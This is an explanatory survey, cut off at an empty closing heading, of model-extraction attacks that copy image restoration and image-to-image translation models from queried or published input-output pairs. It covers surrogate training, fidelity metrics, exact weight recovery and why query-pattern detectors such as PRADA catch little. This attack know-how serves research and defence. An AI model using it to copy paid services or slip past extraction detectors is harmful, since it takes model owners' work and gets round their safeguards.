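# Model extraction of image restoration and image-to-image models through API queries

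## Image-to-image models, query access and measures of a successful copy

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model from its outputs. Someone collects inputs and the original model's outputs for them, then trains a second model (the surrogate) to give the same outputs, without seeing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or training data of the original (the victim model). A query is one input sent to the victim model and the output it returns. Most research on extraction has dealt with classifiers, which return a label, whereas image-to-image models return an image. Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first extraction attack on image translation models in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*.

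### The models and how they learn

Image restoration models recover a clean image from a degraded one. A denoiser removes the grain from a photograph, and a 4x super-resolution model enlarges a picture to four times its width and height, returning sixteen pixels for every pixel it receives. Image-to-image translation models map an image to a corresponding image of another kind. For example, a virtual stainer takes a scan of a tissue slide, typically stained with hematoxylin and eosin, and computes how the same tissue would look under a different stain.

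Mathematically, all three are regression. The model is a function $f$ from an input image $x$ to an output image, and training pushes $f(x)$ towards a correct image $y$ over many pairs. For a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels, the model has to predict 786,432 numbers. Pairs for a denoiser are easy to make, because an engineer can take clean photographs and add noise. For a virtual stainer, a laboratory has to stain real tissue. For some tasks, such as turning a horse into a zebra, no pairs exist. Methods such as CycleGAN instead learn from two unmatched sets of images, with a penalty when an image translated to the other set and back differs from the original.

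In non-blind restoration, every image has the same known degradation, while in blind restoration the degradation varies from image to image. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, tested copying in both settings, and the supplement to *Imitating the Functionality* (2026) gives the details. Their non-blind denoising task fixes the noise at a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the blind one draws it from between 5 and 55. Their non-blind super-resolution task shrinks every image by the same bicubic interpolation. For two of the three datasets, the blind version blurs images with varying kernels, shrinks them by a randomly chosen method and then adds a random amount of noise. The distinction matters for copying because one input-output pair from a blind model shows how it treats only one degradation.

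A degraded image does not determine the clean one, since the same blurred pixels could have come from grass or gravel. The training loss determines which output the model learns to produce. Under the L2 loss, $\|f(x)-y\|_2^2$, the optimal output is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, the average of all clean images that could lie behind $x$, weighted by how plausible each is. Averaging many sharp textures gives a blurry image. The L1 loss, which sums absolute differences, leads to the median at each pixel and has a similar effect. Both are distortion losses, as is the Charbonnier loss, a smoothed L1.

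A perceptual loss compares the output with the correct image in the internal features of another trained network, and so forgives some pixel differences that leave the features alone. An adversarial loss brings in a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the model's outputs from real images while the model learns to fool it. The pair forms a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A blurry average gives itself away to a discriminator, so the model has to commit to one sharp possibility. Practical systems mix these terms. Pix2Pix, a widely used translation method, minimizes

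$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \lambda\,\|f(x)-y\|_1,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much pixel accuracy counts against realism. SRGAN, a super-resolution model, combines L2, perceptual and adversarial terms, whereas the older SRCNN uses L2 alone.

### What the attacker sees

An attacker has roughly three forms of access. A cloud service offers an API, through which a customer's program uploads an image and receives the result for a fee. Some vendors instead sell a program that runs on the customer's own machine. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* that such a program typically encapsulates or encrypts the model, but the buyer can run it without limit. In the third form, the attacker cannot query the model and works from example pairs that its owner has published on a website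 or in a scientific paper. The attacker then cannot choose the images or their number, and the file format may have compressed them.

The work on single-example copying moved from one of these settings to another. Its first version, Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli (2024), in *Stealing Image-to-Image Translation Models With a Single Query*, described a model behind an API; the retitled version starts from published pairs. The training problem is the same in both. Given inputs $x$ and the victim model's outputs $f(x)$, the attacker looks for a surrogate $g$ that solves

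$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(g(x), f(x)\big),$$

with $d$ some measure of distance between images.

The attacker cannot see the victim model's weights, architecture or training data, but knows what the model is for and can gather public images of roughly the right sort. For style transfer, Szyller and colleagues also assume that the attacker has none of the artworks from which the victim model learned its style. This assumption is reasonable for a studio's private drawings but strict for Monet's paintings, which anyone can download. Experiments do not always keep to these limits. In their main restoration tests, Spingarn and Michaeli gave the surrogate the same architecture as the victim model, which a real attacker might not know, though they also tested mismatched architectures.

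Szyller and colleagues name two commercial motives for extracting a model: to keep using its function without paying, or to sell a rival service at a lower price. Mi and colleagues list prices between \$0.0064 and \$0.09 per image at three image translation services, so a heavy user could save money with a copy. A third motive is to prepare further attacks. With a local copy, an attacker can search for adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that make a model fail) for as long as they like and then try them on the victim model.

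Someone building a rival service needs a copy that produces good pictures, even if they don't match the victim model's pixel for pixel. For rehearsing an attack on the victim model, the copy has to behave like the original, including its mistakes.

### Fidelity and task performance

Two quantities capture that difference. With $f$ for the victim model, $g$ for the surrogate and $y$ for the correct image,

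$$\text{fidelity: } \mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(g(x), f(x)\big), \qquad \text{task performance: } \mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(g(x), y\big).$$

When $d$ is a distance, lower is better for both measures. Style transfer has no single correct $y$, so researchers compare the surrogate's outputs with a collection of images in the intended style. Mi and colleagues define the same two measures under other names. They remark that the two "can vary independently" and that a surrogate might outperform its victim. They also note that an attacker without images from the target domain can measure only fidelity.

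The usual choice of $d$ for restoration is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which reverses the direction, so that higher means closer:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{RMSE}} \text{ dB}$$

for 8-bit images, where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between corresponding pixels. Halving the error adds about 6 dB. Spingarn and Michaeli count a copy as successful when its outputs differ from the victim model's by an RMSE below 5, and $20\log_{10}(255/5) = 34.15$ dB. An error of 5 is about 2% of the full range. The cut-off is a convention, and results crowd around it: in one of their denoising tests the surrogate reached 34.13 dB, an RMSE of 5.01, and so counts as a failure.

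PSNRs from several experiments show that fidelity and task performance are only loosely related. Spingarn and Michaeli trained two versions of a network that predicts a nuclear stain from an actin stain in microscope images, one with L2 loss and one with the Pix2Pix method. They then copied each version from a single pair of images. Szyller and colleagues copied a 4x super-resolution model with 2,650 queried images. Mi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with enlarged anime frames.

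| Victim model | Surrogate against victim (fidelity) | Victim against correct image | Surrogate against correct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear stain, L2 loss (Spingarn and Michaeli) | 34.56 dB | 26.15 dB | 24.58 dB |
| Nuclear stain, Pix2Pix (Spingarn and Michaeli) | 28.56 dB | 25.13 dB | 23.86 dB |
| Super-resolution, DIV2K photographs (Szyller and colleagues) | 24.74 dB | 24.67 dB | 23.24 dB |
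| Super-resolution, anime frames (Mi and colleagues) | 29.73 dB | 34.56 dB | 29.73 dB |

The surrogate of the L2-trained stain model has high fidelity but modest task performance. It passes the 34.15 dB fidelity threshold but scores 24.58 dB against the true stain, mostly because the victim model itself scored only 26.15 dB. The DIV2K surrogate's fidelity is almost 10 dB lower, but it scores 1.43 dB below its victim on the task, a slightly smaller gap than the stain surrogate's. Its output is about as far from the victim model's, pixel by pixel, as the victim's is from the ground truth.

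The triangle inequality explains the asymmetry. On any one set of images, the surrogate's RMSE from the correct images cannot exceed its RMSE from the victim model plus the victim's own RMSE from the correct images, so high fidelity guarantees task performance not much worse than the victim's. Good task performance does not guarantee high fidelity, because two models that each have an RMSE of 12 grey levels from the correct images can have an RMSE from each other of anywhere between 0 and 24.

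### What the scores leave out

PSNR treats all pixel errors alike. A faint haze over a whole image and one badly invented detail can have the same RMSE, and a sharp texture shifted by a pixel or two scores worse than a blur. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows $a$ and $b$ taken from the same place in two images:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

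where $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM is more sensitive to lost structure than PSNR is, but because of the covariance term it still punishes a plausible texture in slightly the wrong place, and common implementations look only at brightness, which is awkward for stains, where colour carries the diagnosis. PSNR and SSIM can even disagree about which model is better. On the DIV2K test photographs, Szyller and colleagues found the surrogate behind its victim in PSNR (23.24 against 24.67 dB) and ahead of it in SSIM (0.80 against 0.74), though the spread across runs is wide enough that neither gap deserves much weight.

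LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images in the feature space of a trained network, with lower values for more similar images. It tolerates small displacements, but it can't detect differences that the network's features don't capture. Features learned from everyday photographs may miss differences that matter to a pathologist.

All of these scores compare images in pairs. The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, compares two sets. It passes every image through Inception-v3, an image classification network, summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

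$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID suits style transfer, where no correct image exists. But it would not change if the outputs were shuffled so that every selfie received somebody else's cartoon. It can therefore show that the surrogate produces the same kind of picture as the victim model, but not that their outputs match for a given selfie. Szyller and colleagues show selfies that both models turned into convincing anime faces with different features. FID values also have no fixed scale across tasks, and small test sets inflate them. Mi and colleagues used 200 and 150 test images for commercial services, which is few for a feature space with 2,048 dimensions. They sensibly also reported the Kernel Inception Distance, a related score that avoids this bias.

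Their laboratory FID figures again show that surrogates with similar fidelity to their victims can differ in how well they match the target style. Their surrogates for turning horses into zebras and photographs into Van Goghs had nearly equal fidelity, with FIDs of 57.87 and 59.09. Measured against the target style, the Van Gogh surrogate's FID was within 0.22 of its victim's, while the zebra surrogate's was 19.55 worse than its victim's.

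Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 participants to rate styled images from 1 to 5, because metrics don't always reflect what people see. For anime faces, the victim model averaged 3.11 and the surrogate 3.08, although their FID scores against real anime faces differed clearly (56.06 and 69.42 on one benchmark). The ratings reflect task performance, because participants judged whether each image looked like a good anime version of the selfie and were not asked whether the two models' outputs matched.

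### Agreement without copying

Suppose a company finds a rival's denoiser whose outputs match its own at 35 dB. That looks damning, but the L2 loss offers an innocent explanation. Write $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ for the average of the plausible clean images. Two restorers trained separately on data of the same kind both aim at $m$, and each misses it by some error of its own, so that $f_1 = m + e_1$ and $f_2 = m + e_2$. Then

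$$\mathbb{E}\|f_1-y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|y-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|f_1-f_2\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|e_1-e_2\|^2.$$

The first term on the left, the part of the clean image that cannot be recovered from $x$, is often the larger one, and it drops out when the models are compared with each other. In an invented but realistic example, the unrecoverable part has an RMSE of 12 and each model's output differs from $m$ by an RMSE of 3.5, with independent errors. Each model then has a PSNR of about 26.2 dB against the clean image. The two outputs differ from each other by an RMSE of $3.5\sqrt{2} \approx 4.95$, or 34.2 dB, which is close enough for one model to be mistaken for a copy of the other.

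Measurements on denoisers suggest that this is more than a theoretical worry. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers with L2 loss on two sets of face photographs with no images in common. They then used each denoiser as a diffusion model, which turns pure noise into a picture by denoising it step by step. Networks trained on 100 images or fewer reproduced their own training faces, but with about 100,000 training images, both networks turned the same starting noise into nearly the same new face. The researchers conclude that the two had learned essentially the same denoising function.

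Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found the same with 30,000 faces in each half and across two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer. By pixel error, images from the separately trained models were closer to each other than to their nearest neighbours in the training data. A linear denoiser that uses only the mean and covariance of the training images predicts much of this agreement. When the researchers split the data so that those statistics differed, the agreement dropped markedly. The innocent explanation is therefore weaker for two companies whose training images have little in common.

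Their theory also predicts where independent models should still disagree. For linear denoisers, the disagreement along a direction of image variation with variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the noise variance adjusted for the finite size of the training set. The disagreement is greatest when $\lambda = \kappa$. The models differ in the broad shading of a face at high noise and in fine detail at low noise. These differences shrink as the training sets grow.

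None of these results can be compared directly with the 34.15 dB figure. The experiments used small images of faces (32 × 32 pixels in Wang and colleagues' main experiment), which are a narrow class of image, and they compared the results of many denoising steps rather than a restorer's single pass over a photograph. The extraction studies could provide a comparable figure by training a second restorer on separate data and reporting its PSNR against the victim model, but their main comparisons do not include one. In the closest test, Spingarn and Michaeli trained models from scratch on the same one to three images that they used for copying. Those models matched the correct images far less well than the surrogates did, so the surrogates clearly learned something from the victim model's outputs that they could not have learned from the correct images alone. The test does not show how a model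 that a competitor trained on its own large dataset would compare.

For models trained with an adversarial loss, close agreement should be stronger evidence of copying, because many sharp images can satisfy a discriminator and two independent models are less likely to produce the same one. This also has not yet been measured on restoration models.

Work on proving ownership starts from this problem. *LiteGuard* (2026) treats verification as deciding whether a suspect model is a pirated copy or was trained independently. *Fingerprinting Deep Image Restoration Models* (2023) compares the suspect and source models' responses to a "critical image", constructed with patterns that bring out differences between restoration models.

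## How copying an image model differs from copying a classifier

Most extraction methods were developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers that introduce ways of stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which target image classifiers. An attacker copying a denoiser or a style-transfer model gets far more data from each query but loses the usual guide for choosing queries.

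### How attackers copy classifiers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much an attacker can learn when a classifier returns a probability for each class as well as a label. Their simplest victim model, logistic regression, multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and converts the sum into a probability with a known function $\sigma$. The attacker can invert $\sigma$, so each query yields a linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $\beta$:

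$$w \cdot x + \beta = \sigma^{-1}(f(x)).$$

With $d+1$ linearly independent inputs, the attacker can solve for all $d+1$ unknowns. Extracting the models in the experiments took 41 queries on average. A model with $c$ classes returns $c$ probabilities, so each query gives $c$ equations. The approach also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, though the researchers had to fit its equations by gradient descent. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the network on 99.96% of test inputs.

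Labels alone reveal less than probabilities. The most useful inputs are then those near the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. An attacker can find a point on it by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a provisional surrogate, queries the target with the inputs for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain, and trains the surrogate again. For multiclass linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 100 times as many queries with labels alone as with probabilities.

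Later attacks on deep networks differ mainly in where their queries come from. Knockoff Nets (2019) sends public photographs and can use reinforcement learning to choose them. ActiveThief (2020) chooses its queries by active learning, which favours inputs with uncertain labels. Data-free attacks use no real images and instead train a generator to produce images for which the surrogate and the victim model give different outputs. They use extra queries to estimate how the victim's output responds to small changes in the image. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, most experiments on image classifiers used fewer than 50,000 queries, but data-free attacks usually need millions.

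Part of that expense comes from the generator, which starts out producing noise. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) replaces it with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that already produces recognizable pictures. The method searches the generator's internal representation for images that maximize the entropy of the victim model's class probabilities, which is highest where the classifier is undecided. It then queries a cluster of slight variations on each image. On photographs of house numbers, the surrogate's predictions matched the victim's on 52.1% of images after 2,000 queries, compared with 45.2% for Knockoff Nets and 35.6% for a data-free attack. With 100,000 queries, rival methods overtook it on four of the five datasets. These results are hard to interpret because they are for label-only access, where a bare label has zero entropy and the published algorithm gives no other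 signal to steer the search.

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method. They prompt a diffusion model for "a photo of" each class and train the surrogate on the resulting images before querying the victim model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the surrogate reached 80.6% accuracy with no queries and 87.86% after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the victim. Most of the surrogate's accuracy therefore came from the diffusion model rather than the victim.

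### How much one response reveals

A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values of 8 bits each, which is roughly 6.3 million bits in total, or about 630,000 times as many.

That ratio greatly overstates the attacker's gain. If the victim model is deterministic, the information in a response is the conditional entropy $H(f(x) \mid x)$, the attacker's uncertainty about the output after seeing the input. A denoiser's input already contains most of the picture. In 4x super-resolution, the broad shapes and colours have to agree with the small image, so only the fine detail is uncertain. Neighbouring pixels also resemble each other, and the model treats similar patches in similar ways, so once the attacker has seen how it handles one patch of clear sky, the next adds almost no information.

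Labels are also partly predictable, so they give the attacker less than 10 bits of new information per response. If a public classifier predicts the victim's label 80% of the time, and the other 999 labels are equally likely when it fails, a response carries about 2.7 bits on average.

One response from an image model can reveal more than one from a classifier, but its pixels can also be redundant. Suppose the victim model is a single 5 × 5 filter, which computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the 25 input pixels around it. Ignoring the borders, one greyscale response of 512 × 512 pixels gives 262,144 equations in 25 unknowns, so one textured photograph is enough to determine all the weights. A uniformly grey image gives the same equation 262,144 times and reveals only the sum of the weights. Extracting a logistic regression classifier with the same input size would take 262,145 queries,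 because it has one weight per pixel plus a bias and returns only one number per query.

Real restorers are nonlinear and have many more weights, but convolutional ones also repeat one operation across the image. In the standard version of DnCNN, a denoiser from 2017, each output pixel depends on a 35 × 35 region of the input. A 512 × 512 image holds 196 such regions side by side. Overlapping regions provide some extra information, while repetitive regions provide less, so it is more sensible to estimate that one response is worth a few hundred training examples than to count each of its 786,432 colour values as one. That still makes the single-example copying by Spingarn and Michaeli less surprising.

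Image queries also cost more. In their 2024 paper, Mi and colleagues compared prices per image:

| Service | Image translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu AI Cloud | \$0.0064–0.0614 | \$0.00029–0.00041 |
| Imglarger | \$0.09 | not listed |
| VanceAI | \$0.035 | not listed |
| Amazon | not listed | \$0.0008–0.001 |
| Google Cloud | not listed | \$0.001–0.0015 |

At those prices, 2,000 image translations would cost between about \$13 and \$180, and 50,000 classifications between about \$15 and \$75. The higher price per image translation cancels much of the saving from making fewer queries, though neither total would deter a commercial rival.

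### Choosing queries without a decision boundary

When a classifier's label or confidence changes between two queries, the attacker learns that the input has crossed the boundary or moved closer to it, and can choose the next query accordingly. A restorer has no such boundary and returns no confidence score. Its output varies with almost any change in the input, and every response is a complete picture, whether or not the attacker learns anything new from it. Mi and colleagues concluded that nobody knew which output images carry the most information about the victim model, and they worked on the surrogate's training instead of looking for better queries.

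Being unable to search for decision boundaries may matter less than it seems, because such searches do not always help much against classifiers either. When Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks from labels alone, neither line searches nor adaptive retraining did much better than random inputs. The early lead of *DiMEx* also disappeared on most datasets as the number of queries grew.

An attacker can also choose queries deliberately when copying an image model. In the filter example, varied textures make better queries than blank walls, and for a blind restorer the queries should cover many kinds of degradation. An attacker could also train several surrogates on the pairs collected so far and query the images on which their outputs differ most. The disagreement objective used in data-free extraction also applies, since the pixel difference between the surrogate's and victim's outputs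 is easy to compute. It is an open question how much these methods would reduce the number of queries needed to copy an image model.

### What the loss and the scores compare

When a classifier returns only labels, its surrogate usually learns by minimizing the cross-entropy $-\log g_k(x)$, where $k$ is the label the victim model returned and $g_k(x)$ is the probability the surrogate gives to it. The label is "cat" whether the victim put 51% or 99% on cats, so the training target doesn't include the victim's confidence. With an image model, the loss compares every pixel of the surrogate's output $g(x)$ with the same pixel of the victim's output $f(x)$. A small error in the shade of a wall therefore produces a small correction, even when the two pictures look alike.

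The surrogate's training target is also less ambiguous than the victim's was. A noisy image could have come from many different clean ones, but the victim's output $f(x)$ is fixed for each input $x$. Some diffusion-based restorers are an exception because they add fresh randomness on every run. In principle, a surrogate trained with plain L2 loss could therefore reproduce even the sharp textures of a victim trained with an adversarial loss. In practice, if the surrogate can't predict where the victim will put each blade of grass, it still gets its lowest L2 error by producing a blur.

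Classifier scores are simpler than image measures. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the surrogate gives the correct label, and fidelity is the share for which it gives the same label as the victim model. Oliynyk and colleagues adopt three attacker goals that Jagielski and others proposed in 2020: high accuracy on the task, high fidelity on a particular kind of input, or functional equivalence, which means matching the victim on every possible input. All three also apply to image models if a chosen threshold replaces the exact match. Unlike PSNR, classifier fidelity has a maximum of 100% and a baseline that guessing would reach.

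Accuracy and fidelity are also more closely linked in good classifiers than in image restorers. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs must agree on at least 90%, because together they get at most 10% wrong. Shi and colleagues' surrogate must have agreed with its victim on more than 73% of the test images before it had seen any of the victim's labels, because both were often right. A copied restorer's PSNR against the clean images is much weaker evidence that it matches its victim, so researchers need to measure its fidelity separately.

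Papers on classifiers often report a third score, transferability, which is how often an adversarial example made for the surrogate also fools the victim model. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but for a restorer the researcher has to decide how much damage to the output counts as success. Even for classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that the published figures could not be compared, because papers used different attack methods and allowed alterations of very different sizes.

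### Why boundary detectors have little to find

Some defences look for signs of a search in a customer's queries. PRADA, a detector for classification services, measures the distances between the queries and flags them if the distances don't follow the bell curve expected of ordinary use. Thesia and Suthar propose a detector with two checks. The first flags inputs that several smaller classifiers label differently from the main model, because such inputs tend to lie near a decision boundary. The second flags successive queries that move in a consistent direction through the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, PRADA reduced the success rate of Thesia and Suthar's attack from 84.9% to 61.2%, and the two checks together reduced it to 21.6%. The researchers tested their own defence against their own attack, so an attacker who knew about the checks might do better.

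The disagreement check has no direct counterpart for a denoiser, which assigns no labels. An owner could compare the outputs of several denoisers, but these also differ on difficult photographs sent by honest customers. PRADA and the direction check would still run on an image service, since they need only the queries or their features. They would probably detect little, because an attacker with no boundary to approach has less reason to adjust each query based on the last. In their attack on commercial services, Mi and colleagues sent randomly selected photographs of faces and landscapes, much as an ordinary customer might. An attacker who used a generator or looked for queries on which surrogates disagree would be easier to detect. The number of queries may still reveal an attacker, but not one who works from published pairs and sends no queries.

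### Recovering the exact weights

A surrogate imitates the victim model's outputs but usually has different weights. Other research aims to compute the original weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the network like a cipher and its weights like the secret key. The attack relies on the ReLU, a common unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that the slope of its output changes only where a neuron switches on or off.

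For a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j) + c.$$

The attacker first searches for an input $x$ at which exactly one neuron $j$ is about to switch, so that $w_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$. Then they take a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards along input coordinate $i$ (written $e_i$) and compute

$$f(x+\varepsilon e_i) + f(x-\varepsilon e_i) - 2f(x) = \varepsilon\, a_j\, |w_{ji}|.$$

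The other neurons cancel out because they behave linearly over such a short distance. Repeating the measurement for every coordinate gives the sizes of all the weights into neuron $j$, up to a common factor. Queries that change two coordinates at once then determine the weights' relative signs. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, accounts for its effect and moves on to the next. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries, with a worst-case output error of $2^{-25}$.

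Later work removed some of the limits. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the number of neurons and demonstrated the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 1.2 million parameters. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovers weights from labels alone, in experiments on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. However, in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues reconstructed two CIFAR-10 classifiers using privileged access to gradients and hidden activations, but the reconstructions agreed with the originals on only 56.40% and 58.29% of predictions.

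It is unclear whether anyone has applied exact weight recovery to an image-to-image network. The work closest to that case is Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, which uses all the outputs of a network instead of one. When a neuron switches, the slopes of every output with respect to the inputs change together. The matrix of these changes has rank one:

$$J_1 - J_2 = c\,r^{\mathsf T},$$

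where $J_1$ and $J_2$ hold the slopes on either side of the switch. Every non-zero row is a multiple of the same vector $r$, which contains the information about the neuron's incoming weights. The attacker can combine the rows to reduce numerical error without sending more queries. An image model could supply thousands of such rows. Abad and colleagues found that the method improved recovery at limited precision, particularly with 32-bit numbers, and they tested it down to 16-bit ones.

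Ordinary image files are coarser still. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic and unprocessed outputs, whereas an 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels from 0 to 255. Rounding the three outputs in their formula can change the result by up to two grey levels. The smallest step in the input is one grey level, and a denoiser's output at a given pixel typically changes by less than that in response, so the rounding error hides the bend from a single neuron. Larger steps would make the bend easier to see but would also switch other neurons on or off. A convolutional layer with 64 channels has nearly 17 million neurons on a 512 × 512 image, compared with 2,048 hidden neurons in the whole CIFAR-10 classifier.

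The label-only attack suggests that coarse outputs don't fully prevent extraction. It finds inputs where the label changes, and an attacker could similarly look for inputs where a rounded pixel jumps from 127 to 128. But locating such a point precisely requires very fine adjustments to the input, which an 8-bit file doesn't allow. Rounding the input may therefore be a greater obstacle than rounding the output. JPEG compression is another obstacle, because it discards detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and so mixes the errors of neighbouring values. A service that accepts and returns 16-bit files, which are common in microscopy, would remove some of this protection.

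The network's activation function also matters. Carlini and colleagues call piecewise-linear activation the only assumption fundamental to their attack, and they wrote in 2020 that all leading models satisfied it. Transformer-based restoration models such as SwinIR and Restormer now commonly use GELU, which is smooth and so lacks the bends the attack relies on.

Surrogate training avoids these difficulties. Rounding to whole grey levels introduces an RMSE of about 0.29, or a PSNR of 59 dB, far above the 34.15 dB threshold for a successful copy.

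## Training a surrogate on thousands of queried images

Graphics researchers imitated image filters from examples long before anyone studied the practice as an attack. They wanted filters that were easier to design, faster to run or easier to tune, but like model thieves, they worked from images before and after processing.

### Learning an image operator from examples

*Image Analogies* (Hertzmann, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001) takes a picture $A$, a filtered version $A'$ and a new picture $B$, and aims to produce a $B'$ that relates to $B$ as $A'$ relates to $A$. It does this by search, without a neural network. For each pixel of $B'$, the program finds the pixel in the example pair with the most similar surroundings, comparing 5 × 5 neighbourhoods at the current resolution and 3 × 3 neighbourhoods at the next coarser one, and copies its filtered colour. A second search favours pixels that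 continue a patch already copied, which often looks better than the closest numerical match.

In one demonstration, Hertzmann and colleagues ran a photograph through a digital watercolour filter and used that single pair of images to give other photographs a similar look. In today's terms, they copied a filter with one query. They noted that infinitely many transformations could in principle fit a single pair, and that their method often missed larger structures such as broad brush strokes because it modelled only low-level statistics.

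Chen, Xu and Koltun (2017), in *Fast Image Processing with Fully-Convolutional Networks*, wanted to speed up image processing. They chose ten image operators, including smoothing, haze removal and pencil drawing, which took 9.5 seconds on average to process a picture of about 1.75 megapixels. They ran each operator on 2,500 photographs and trained a small network on the results with a mean squared error loss. The network processed a picture in 0.19 seconds. On new photographs, its outputs had an average PSNR of 36.04 dB relative to the original operators' outputs, compared with 21.75 dB for the unprocessed photographs. Networks trained on a different photo collection did nearly as well.

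That average is above the 34.15 dB that Spingarn and Michaeli later chose as their threshold for a successful copy, but some of the copies were weaker. The mean squared error across the ten operators was 59.1, or an RMSE of 7.7 grey levels, whereas the threshold allows 5. Chen and colleagues also tried perceptual and adversarial losses, but neither made the copies more accurate. Pix2Pix, which uses an adversarial loss, averaged only 25.62 dB in their comparison, though it worked at 256 × 256 pixels and they had to enlarge its outputs, which must have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

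The operators in that study were published algorithms. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-box Image Processing using Differentiable Proxies* (Tseng, Yu and colleagues, 2019) deals with closed ones, the image signal processors in cameras, whose many settings affect the picture in complicated ways. An engineer can try a setting and look at the result, but the hardware gives no gradient to show which way to adjust it. The researchers therefore trained a convolutional network to imitate the processor, as one would in model extraction, but used the network's gradients to search for better settings. They report better results than manual tuning in every application they tested, including object detection and extreme low-light imaging.

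### Paired data from an unpaired victim

When Szyller and colleagues applied this kind of training to image translation models, the attacker had an extra advantage. Their first victim model turns photographs into Monet paintings (the paper calls the task "Monet-to-Photo", after its dataset). The photographs have no matching Monet paintings, so the victim's owner has to train on unmatched collections with CycleGAN. Many different mappings satisfy CycleGAN's training objective. One might make clear skies pink and another yellow, as long as CycleGAN's second generator, which turns paintings back into photographs, can undo the change.

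The trained victim model produces one painting for each photograph. The attacker sends photographs $x$ and keeps the answers $f(x)$ to get the matched pairs that the owner lacked. The surrogate can then be trained with the simpler Pix2Pix method, using $f(x)$ in place of the correct image, so the attacker needs no second generator and no Monets. The L1 term in the Pix2Pix loss compares the surrogate's output with a definite target at every pixel, so the surrogate doesn't have to infer what a Monet version of the scene would look like. The surrogate also learns the victim's mistakes, because the loss treats $f(x)$ as correct.

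Szyller and colleagues tested the attack in three settings:

| Task | Victim model and its training images | Queries | Surrogate | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo to Monet | CycleGAN; 6,287 photographs and a set of Monet paintings | 14,034 scenes | Pix2Pix | 4,319 landscapes |
| Selfie to anime | UGATIT; 3,400 selfies and 3,400 anime faces | 162,770 celebrity photographs | Pix2Pix | 13,233 faces |
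| 4x super-resolution | SRGAN; 800 image pairs | 2,650 photographs | SRResNet | 294 photographs |

UGATIT is similar to CycleGAN but adds an attention module that picks out the major features of an image. Selfie2Anime, a public web application, uses this architecture. The researchers trained their own victim model from the data and architecture the application's developers had disclosed instead of querying the application, because its terms restrict scraping and reverse engineering, so all three victims were laboratory models.

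In these experiments, the attacker needs less artwork than was used to train the victim model, but not fewer photographs. The anime attack used 48 times as many photographs as the victim's training set had selfies.

Super-resolution is an exception because its victim model was trained on matched pairs, which anyone can make by shrinking high-resolution photographs. The attack images came from Flickr2K, a public collection of such photographs, so the attacker already had 2,650 high-resolution targets, more than three times as many as the victim was trained on. Training directly on them might have produced a better model without any queries, but Szyller and colleagues don't report that comparison.

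### How close the surrogates came

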